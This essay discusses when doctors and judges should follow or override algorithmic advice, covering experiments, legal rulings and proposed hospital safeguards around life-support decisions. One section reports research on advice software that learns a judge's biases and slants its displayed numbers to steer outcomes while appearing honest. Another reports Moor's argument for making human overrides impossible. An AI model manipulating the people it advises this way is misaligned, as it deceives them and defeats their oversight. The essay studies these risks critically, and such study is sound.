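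Suppose each case has two possible answers. The model is right in a share *a* of cases, the judge overrides it in a share *o*, and a share *q* of those overrides are correct. Each correct override gains a case and each mistaken one loses a case, so the judge's accuracy is

a + o(2q − 1)

Overriding advice improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials, but fewer than a third of those overrides rejected wrong advice. These figures imply that participants were right about 64 percent of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had followed all of the advice.

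Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result from an influential trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave some of their 50 doctors access to a language model, and it hardly improved those doctors' scores. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. That model is now old, but the trial still shows how people can fail to benefit from good advice.

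The table compares it with the two experiments from 2026. The figures for Goh and colleagues are median scores for diagnostic reasoning, and the others are percentages of correct or best-rated answers. The last figure in the row for Chanda and colleagues follows from the counts they published.

| Experiment | Doctors without advice | Doctors with advice | Always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
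| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | 76 | about 90 |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, single recommendation | 47.1 | 56.3 | 31.8 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Doctors corrected the bad advice on sepsis, but in the other two experiments they would have done better to follow the model every time. A doctor often can't know in advance which situation he is in. When Sivaraman and colleagues checked the sepsis software against the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than what the patients' doctors had done, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would probably want help most.

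The formula also counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for life support. If wrongly stopping the woman's treatment is 19 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, a doctor who overrides a recommendation to stop needs to be right more than 5 percent of the time, while one who overrides a recommendation to continue needs to be right more than 95 percent of the time. So her doctor should be much more willing to override the model to continue treatment than to stop it.

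In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override of a formula. The formula predicts, from facts such as a professor's age and interests, that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now predict that he will stay at home, even if the formula is usually better than people at predicting what professors do. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but there is no doubt that his leg is broken or that it will keep him at home.

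The woman's case could also contain a broken leg. Her coma score might be low because a nurse has just given her a strong sedative. The score would then be weak evidence about her brain, and her doctor should set the prediction aside. But people who look for such exceptions tend to find too many. If the doctor overrides the prediction because she seems to be a fighter, he is relying on a fact that is neither clear nor known to predict survival.

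A judge also has to know what the formula already includes. If the model has already lowered the woman's chances because she is 70, a doctor who lowers them again for that reason counts her age twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2016 investigation which found that American judges did not fully understand how the risk scores they received were calculated, partly because the formula was a trade secret. A judge in that position can't tell whether the score already includes a striking fact about a defendant.

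### Advice that steers

The advice so far has been honest, though sometimes wrong. Xu and Dean ask what would happen if designers built software that learned how a particular judge reacts to advice, then slanted its advice to produce the decisions the designers wanted.

In one of their examples, a loan manager underrates high probabilities. If *n* is the chance of repayment on his screen, he acts as though it were

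√n / (√n + √(1 − n))

When the software shows the true chance, 0.80, the manager acts as though it were 0.67 and is too cautious. If it shows 0.94 instead, he acts as though the chance were 0.80. Xu and Dean call this full control, and it is possible whenever some displayed number would lead the judge to the decision the designers want. The software can learn the manager's habits while it still shows the true figures, by comparing how he treats applicants who look alike to him but have different scores.

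This manager never acts on the number he sees, yet the software's designers get exactly the result they want. A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that he overrides the software every time. So a high override rate doesn't prove that a judge is independent.

Steering a judge becomes harder once he notices it. Suppose the woman's risk of death is 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, and her optimistic doctor always halves the odds he is shown, so that he would act as though her risk were 82 percent. If the software doubles the odds and shows 95 percent, he will act on the true 90 percent. But once he discovers the doubling, he can divide the odds by four and return to 82 percent, and the software would then have to show 97 percent to bring him back to 90. If this continues, the screen will show nearly 100 percent for almost everyone, and the doctor will learn nothing from it.

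Xu and Dean also show that when each side anticipates the other, the judge can learn from the software only that the true figure lies within some range. The more the judge's aims differ from the designers', the less the judge can learn, and in the extreme case the software gives the same advice about everybody.

These results assume that the software has the exact risk and that the judge has no relevant information the software lacks. Both assumptions make steering easier. A doctor who has talked to the woman's children is harder to control, because the software can't account for what they told him. Control also fails if the doctor refuses to do something, such as stop treatment for a patient who wants it, whatever the screen shows.

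Xu and Dean worry about "accountability laundering", in which judges answer for decisions while the software's designers get the outcomes they want. They describe this as a possibility, and say that designers currently build such software to predict accurately, not to control the final decision. Designers could have some of this influence without displaying any false numbers. In the sepsis experiment, the same model produced two kinds of advice. Doctors who saw one recommended treatment chose a best-rated option 56.3 percent of the time, and doctors who saw a list of treatments to avoid did so 42.9 percent of the time.

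A judge influenced in this way might not notice it. In *The Human in Command*, Yildiz (2021) surveyed people at two hospitals and a consulting firm who used BAIT, the Dutch method for modelling judges' choices. Most considered themselves fairly autonomous. The survey was small, and Yildiz wrote the thesis with the company that sells BAIT. But the loan manager presumably feels free too, so even a large, independent survey of how free users feel would not show whether the advice had influenced them.

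### When a signature is not a decision

A designer who sets a threshold decides a policy, so somebody still has to decide what happens to the woman. Her doctor makes that decision if something about her case could have led him to act differently. He can do so without ever overriding the model. If he examines her, talks to her children and finds no good reason to depart from the recommendation, he has decided to stop her treatment.

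Suppose a colleague signs every recommendation to stop treatment without reading anything else. In practice, the people who set the threshold then control what happens to his patients. But they decided only the policy, so nobody decided each case. He is to blame for that because he could have reviewed the cases himself.

Steering brings the designers closer to deciding the cases themselves. They use the doctor's habits to get the result they want for a particular kind of patient. He may have looked carefully at everything except a number he had no reason to distrust. If he would have continued treatment after seeing the true number, the delegation claim is close to the truth, even though he signed the order and believes he made the decision.

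A doctor may also decide one case and simply approve the model's recommendation in the next. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely too heavily on software when a task is complex or they are short of time. The woman's doctor could consider a recommendation carefully at noon, yet approve one without scrutiny at three in the morning, when two new patients are waiting for beds.

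## What a proper advisory role requires

A tired doctor may still approve a model's recommendation unread, even if the hospital has said that the model only advises. In *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn considered how designers might prevent this. John Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007) includes the essay.

### How advice can turn into a decision

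Friedman and Kahn claim that people can be moral agents and that computers, as currently built, can't. From this they conclude that designers should avoid software that leaves its users feeling like parts of a machine, with little sense of having acted, and software that is presented as an agent with intentions of its own.

Their main example is a program that determines when to withdraw life support. They call it APACHE, though one of the two papers they cite for it is the Riyadh team's 1989 study. If the program switched off ventilators by itself, families would see it as a decision maker, and doctors could distance themselves from ending a life. Using it only for advice seems to avoid both problems.

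But Friedman and Kahn describe how the problems could return. If the program's advice is usually good, doctors will come to trust it, and following it may become normal practice. An experienced doctor who disagrees would then be challenging the medical community as well as the program. The program's predictions would determine what happens to patients, even though nobody had changed the program or the rules for using it.

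This is a prediction, and the SUPPORT trial suggests it may not come true, at least not quickly, since doctors who received forecasts mostly carried on as before. Still, Friedman and Kahn cite an experiment that shows how easily people overestimate software. Operators in a simulated nuclear plant failure used an expert system. Although they had been taught its limits, they still expected it to account for cooling system faults it had no information about.

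Friedman and Kahn want future users to help design such systems, as hospital nurses did with a record-keeping system. They also want interfaces that don't imitate people. When someone drags a file onto a picture of a bin, for example, it is clear that the user threw it away.

The premise about moral agency adds little to this advice. A doctor who no longer thinks about his patients is a problem whether he defers to software or to a senior colleague, who is certainly a moral agent. The advice depends on the psychological claim that the way people use a system affects how responsible they feel. Friedman and Kahn say that such questions need evidence. So a hospital can follow their advice without settling whether computers can decide.

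### Three rules that Moor rejects

Moor rejects three simpler safeguards like a rule that people always make the final decision.

The first rule is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. Moor replies that if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives, people's wish to decide would not be a good enough reason to reject those decisions. The second rule is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. But some work, such as long space flights, is so dull or dangerous that it might be better to spare people from it and accept somewhat worse decisions.

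The third rule is that people must always be able to override the computer. Moor imagines that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and that accidents rise sharply whenever people override them. There would then be a strong moral argument for making overrides impossible.

The car example works because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. Moor says computers should never set or rank people's basic goals, and this limit covers cases where people have no such agreement. He argues that people use their basic goals to judge everything else, so they would have nothing left with which to judge a computer's choice of goals. His limit would still allow a computer's estimate of the woman's risk of death to be final.

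### A statistical test for replacing a doctor

If a model can do better than a doctor, letting the doctor keep deciding might seem wrong. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, propose a way to identify which doctors an algorithm should replace. They used records from free health checks for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy, which included doctors' predictions of which pregnancies would go wrong.

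Feng and colleagues describe each doctor by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of abnormal births that she correctly predicted, and the false positive rate is the share of normal births that she wrongly predicted would be abnormal. An algorithm can achieve many pairs of rates, because lowering its threshold raises both.

Suppose a doctor's true positive rate is 30 percent and her false positive rate is 20 percent. Depending on its threshold, the algorithm could match her false positive rate while catching 45 percent of abnormal births, or match her true positive rate with a false positive rate of 10 percent. Any threshold between these two would improve on both her rates, so the algorithm is better however one weighs a missed problem against a false alarm.

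But the doctor's rates are only estimates. The median doctor in the study had made about 400 diagnoses. If 5 percent of those births were abnormal, an assumption for this example, her true positive rate would rest on just 20 cases. Its standard error would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

Her long-run rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, so she might be as good as the algorithm. Feng and colleagues prefer a version of the test that replaces a doctor only if, at some single threshold, the algorithm has at least a 95 percent probability of doing better than she does on both rates.

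The algorithm passed this test against 46.1 percent of the doctors, including 51.2 percent of those who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8 percent of those who had worked only in county hospitals. On new cases, replacing these doctors with the algorithm raised the overall true positive rate by 46.6 percent and cut the false positive rate by 10.1 percent. The algorithm was not especially good. Given one abnormal and one normal birth, it rated the abnormal one as riskier only about 68 percent of the time. But the doctors varied enormously, with some predicting problems for almost everyone and others for hardly anyone.

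Feng and colleagues say their test suits people who make many similar decisions with measurable outcomes. They also assume that each doctor weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way for every patient. This would be a bad way to decide about life support, because patients differ in how they would weigh death against severe disability. And no one can find out which patients would have survived if their treatment had continued. So the test might justify replacing a doctor's estimates of risk, where researchers can check them, but not the doctor's decision about what to do.

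### Is there a right to a human decision?

Lawyers have a similar debate about courts and public agencies. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes two main arguments. Supporters of human judges say that people deserve an explanation that matches how the decision was made, and that modern machine learning often can't give one. Supporters of machines answer that human judges are also opaque and biased, so people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

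Cox thinks that both arguments leave out normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do and can remain even when all the facts are known. Suppose the woman's doctor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that wrongly stopping treatment is 9 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, and a 40 percent chance that it is 49 times as bad. If he adopts the likelier view, the formula gives a threshold of 90 percent risk of death, above which he should stop treatment. If he averages the two views, he gets a ratio of 25 to 1 (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 49) and a threshold of about 96 percent. At a risk of 92 percent, he would stop her treatment if he used the first method but continue it if he used the second.

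Designers usually have to give a machine a fixed objective, which is like adopting one view. Cox objects that this ignores how much is at stake if the view is wrong. But she also argues that a human judge who responds rationally to normative uncertainty will not generally give the kind of explanation that people demand from machines. For example, the doctor who averages acts on a ratio of 25 to 1, although he is certain that the true ratio is either 9 to 1 or 49 to 1.

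Designers could program the average too, so Cox's objection applies more to fixed objectives than to machines in general. His objection is a good reason to leave the ratio to someone who can still change it after talking to the family.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions, for example if the person explicitly consents, and sets stricter conditions for health data. Software that switched off the woman's ventilator would clearly fall under the article. If a doctor signs the order, the hospital can say that the decision wasn't based "solely" on software.

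In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this defence harder to use. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had turned the applicant down. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted the information and said that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender usually couldn't.

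This ruling is close to the delegation claim, since it treats SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, as having made a decision. But whether SCHUFA made a decision depends on how the lender uses the score. If the lender had ignored it, SCHUFA would not have made a decision about the loan. The case was only about credit, but a court might apply the same reasoning to a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow a model.

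The rules may also change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on a position on simplifying data protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

American courts have relied more on warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. Cox notes that the program's developer, citing trade secrecy, did not disclose how it calculated the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for a sentence, and reports containing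 scores must warn judges about the secrecy and other limitations.

The operators in the nuclear plant experiment had been warned too, so warnings may not achieve much. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can check whether this is true, because he had not recorded a sentence before he saw the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse those results, and stop the system. The design must also let them remain aware of automation bias.

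These duties do not apply yet. Many were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in other products (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). The later date probably applies to most software that predicts deaths in intensive care, because it will usually count as a medical device. De Smedt adds that EU lawmakers can limit the Act's requirements where the rules for medical devices already impose equivalent ones.

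### Before the model reaches the ward

The hospital should publish who chose the model's factors, where its weights came from and who set any threshold. The people who design a model and the people who deploy it make different choices, so telling a family that the computer or its designer decided is not enough.

These choices matter even when users are free to ignore the result. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) describes the booking systems of American Airlines and United Airlines, which travel agents used in the 1980s. The systems favoured journeys on a single airline. For a traveller flying with American from Phoenix to New York, they ranked American's onward flight to London above an equally convenient one on British Airways. Agents could book any flight, but they made 90 percent of their bookings from the first screen.

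Publishing this information would reveal some of the companies' trade secrets, and the people named might receive angry letters from bereaved families. Nobody chose the Bahir Dar formula's weight for patients without insurance, because it was fitted to data, but somebody chose to include insurance, and somebody kept it in the formula after seeing the weight. A hospital can name those people, or at least the committee they sat on.

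The hospital should also keep predictions separate from value judgements. The doctor's screen should show the woman's risk of death but not the word "withdraw". The threshold formula and Moor's limit on what computers may choose both support this.

This separation takes time, because somebody has to discuss the possible harms with each family. It may also lead doctors to treat similar patients differently. A deeper objection is that every prediction already contains a value judgement. A team that predicts death within 90 days has chosen not to predict, say, whether patients will be able to live at home. This is a good reason to predict several outcomes. But the woman's children can accept a 90-day prediction and still say that something else matters more to their mother, which is much harder to do if they hear only that the computer recommends withdrawal.

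A model of judges can't fully meet this requirement, because its percentages combine what doctors expect to happen with what they value. The hospital should at least label the percentages as a summary of doctors' choices.

### What the doctor sees, and when

The doctor should write down his own view before he sees the model's result. He is then less likely to overlook evidence the model lacks, and the hospital can find out how often he changes his mind after seeing the result. In *State v. Loomis*, a similar note by the judge would have shown whether the risk score affected the sentence.

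Writing down an answer before seeing the model's advice takes a few minutes, which may be hard to find when two patients are waiting for beds, and a tired doctor could write almost anything. The best objection is that people defend their first answers and so may reject good advice. The dermatologists whom Chanda and colleagues tested answered before they saw a language model's advice, and they still took much of its good advice and some of its bad advice. Since the experiment had no group who saw the advice first, it can't show whether the order helped. For now, the case for this requirement depends more on the records it creates than on evidence of better decisions.

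The doctor also needs to see reasons. Moor distinguishes decisions with clear standards, such as which horse to bet on, from decisions with fuzzy standards, such as which career to pursue. If someone keeps picking winners, it hardly matters whether she can explain how. But people often can't agree on whether a career choice was correct, so they have to look at the reasons for it.

When the model predicts whether the woman will die, the doctor mainly needs to know how accurate it has been for patients like her, but a recommendation to stop her treatment needs to be justified. Even with a prediction, he should see which facts the model used, in case her coma score is low only because of a sedative. BAIT's colour-coded display is one way to show these facts.

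Designers may have to give up some accuracy to build a model whose workings a doctor can follow. A more serious objection is that reasons can mislead, as the model's sources seem to have done in the dermatology experiment. So the screen should list what information the model used and what it left out, without arguing for the result.

### Overrides and who answers for them

The hospital should record the doctor's first view, the model's result and the final decision for every patient. If it records only overrides, it will miss cases where the model changed the doctor's mind. The records could also reveal faults in the software, such as the one that caused the wrong scores at the child-welfare hotline.

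Doctors may worry that a lawyer will use the records against them if they override a model that turns out to be right. They might then follow the model to protect themselves, producing the deference that Friedman and Kahn feared. The hospital can reduce this risk by using the records mainly to review the model, though it may not be able to keep them out of court.

The records also can't show fairly which overrides were right. If the doctor continues treatment against the model's recommendation, the woman may survive, or she may die, which would make his override look wrong. If he stops treatment against the recommendation, she will almost certainly die, and his override will look right. A hospital that counted the overrides that looked right would therefore encourage doctors to stop treatment. Other doctors would need to review these cases, ideally without knowing what happened to the patient.

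Finally, the hospital should name the people who will answer for the outcome. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that if people release systems for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, they are choosing to give up practices that assign responsibility. The hospital should tell the woman's children who is responsible before her treatment stops, while a challenge could still change the outcome.

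The people named need time to answer questions and the authority to suspend the model. Moor would also expect them to keep asking what evidence shows that the model is competent and why using it is better than relying on a person.

The best objection to holding named people responsible is that the doctor will become a scapegoat. He may be the only person the family meets, and he could take the blame for a bad weight or a biased number that he couldn't have detected. The hospital should make him answerable for what he could have checked, such as the woman's coma score and her wishes, and name a manager who answers for the choice of model and any threshold. If it names only the doctor, her children can argue with him, but he can't change the model for the next patient.
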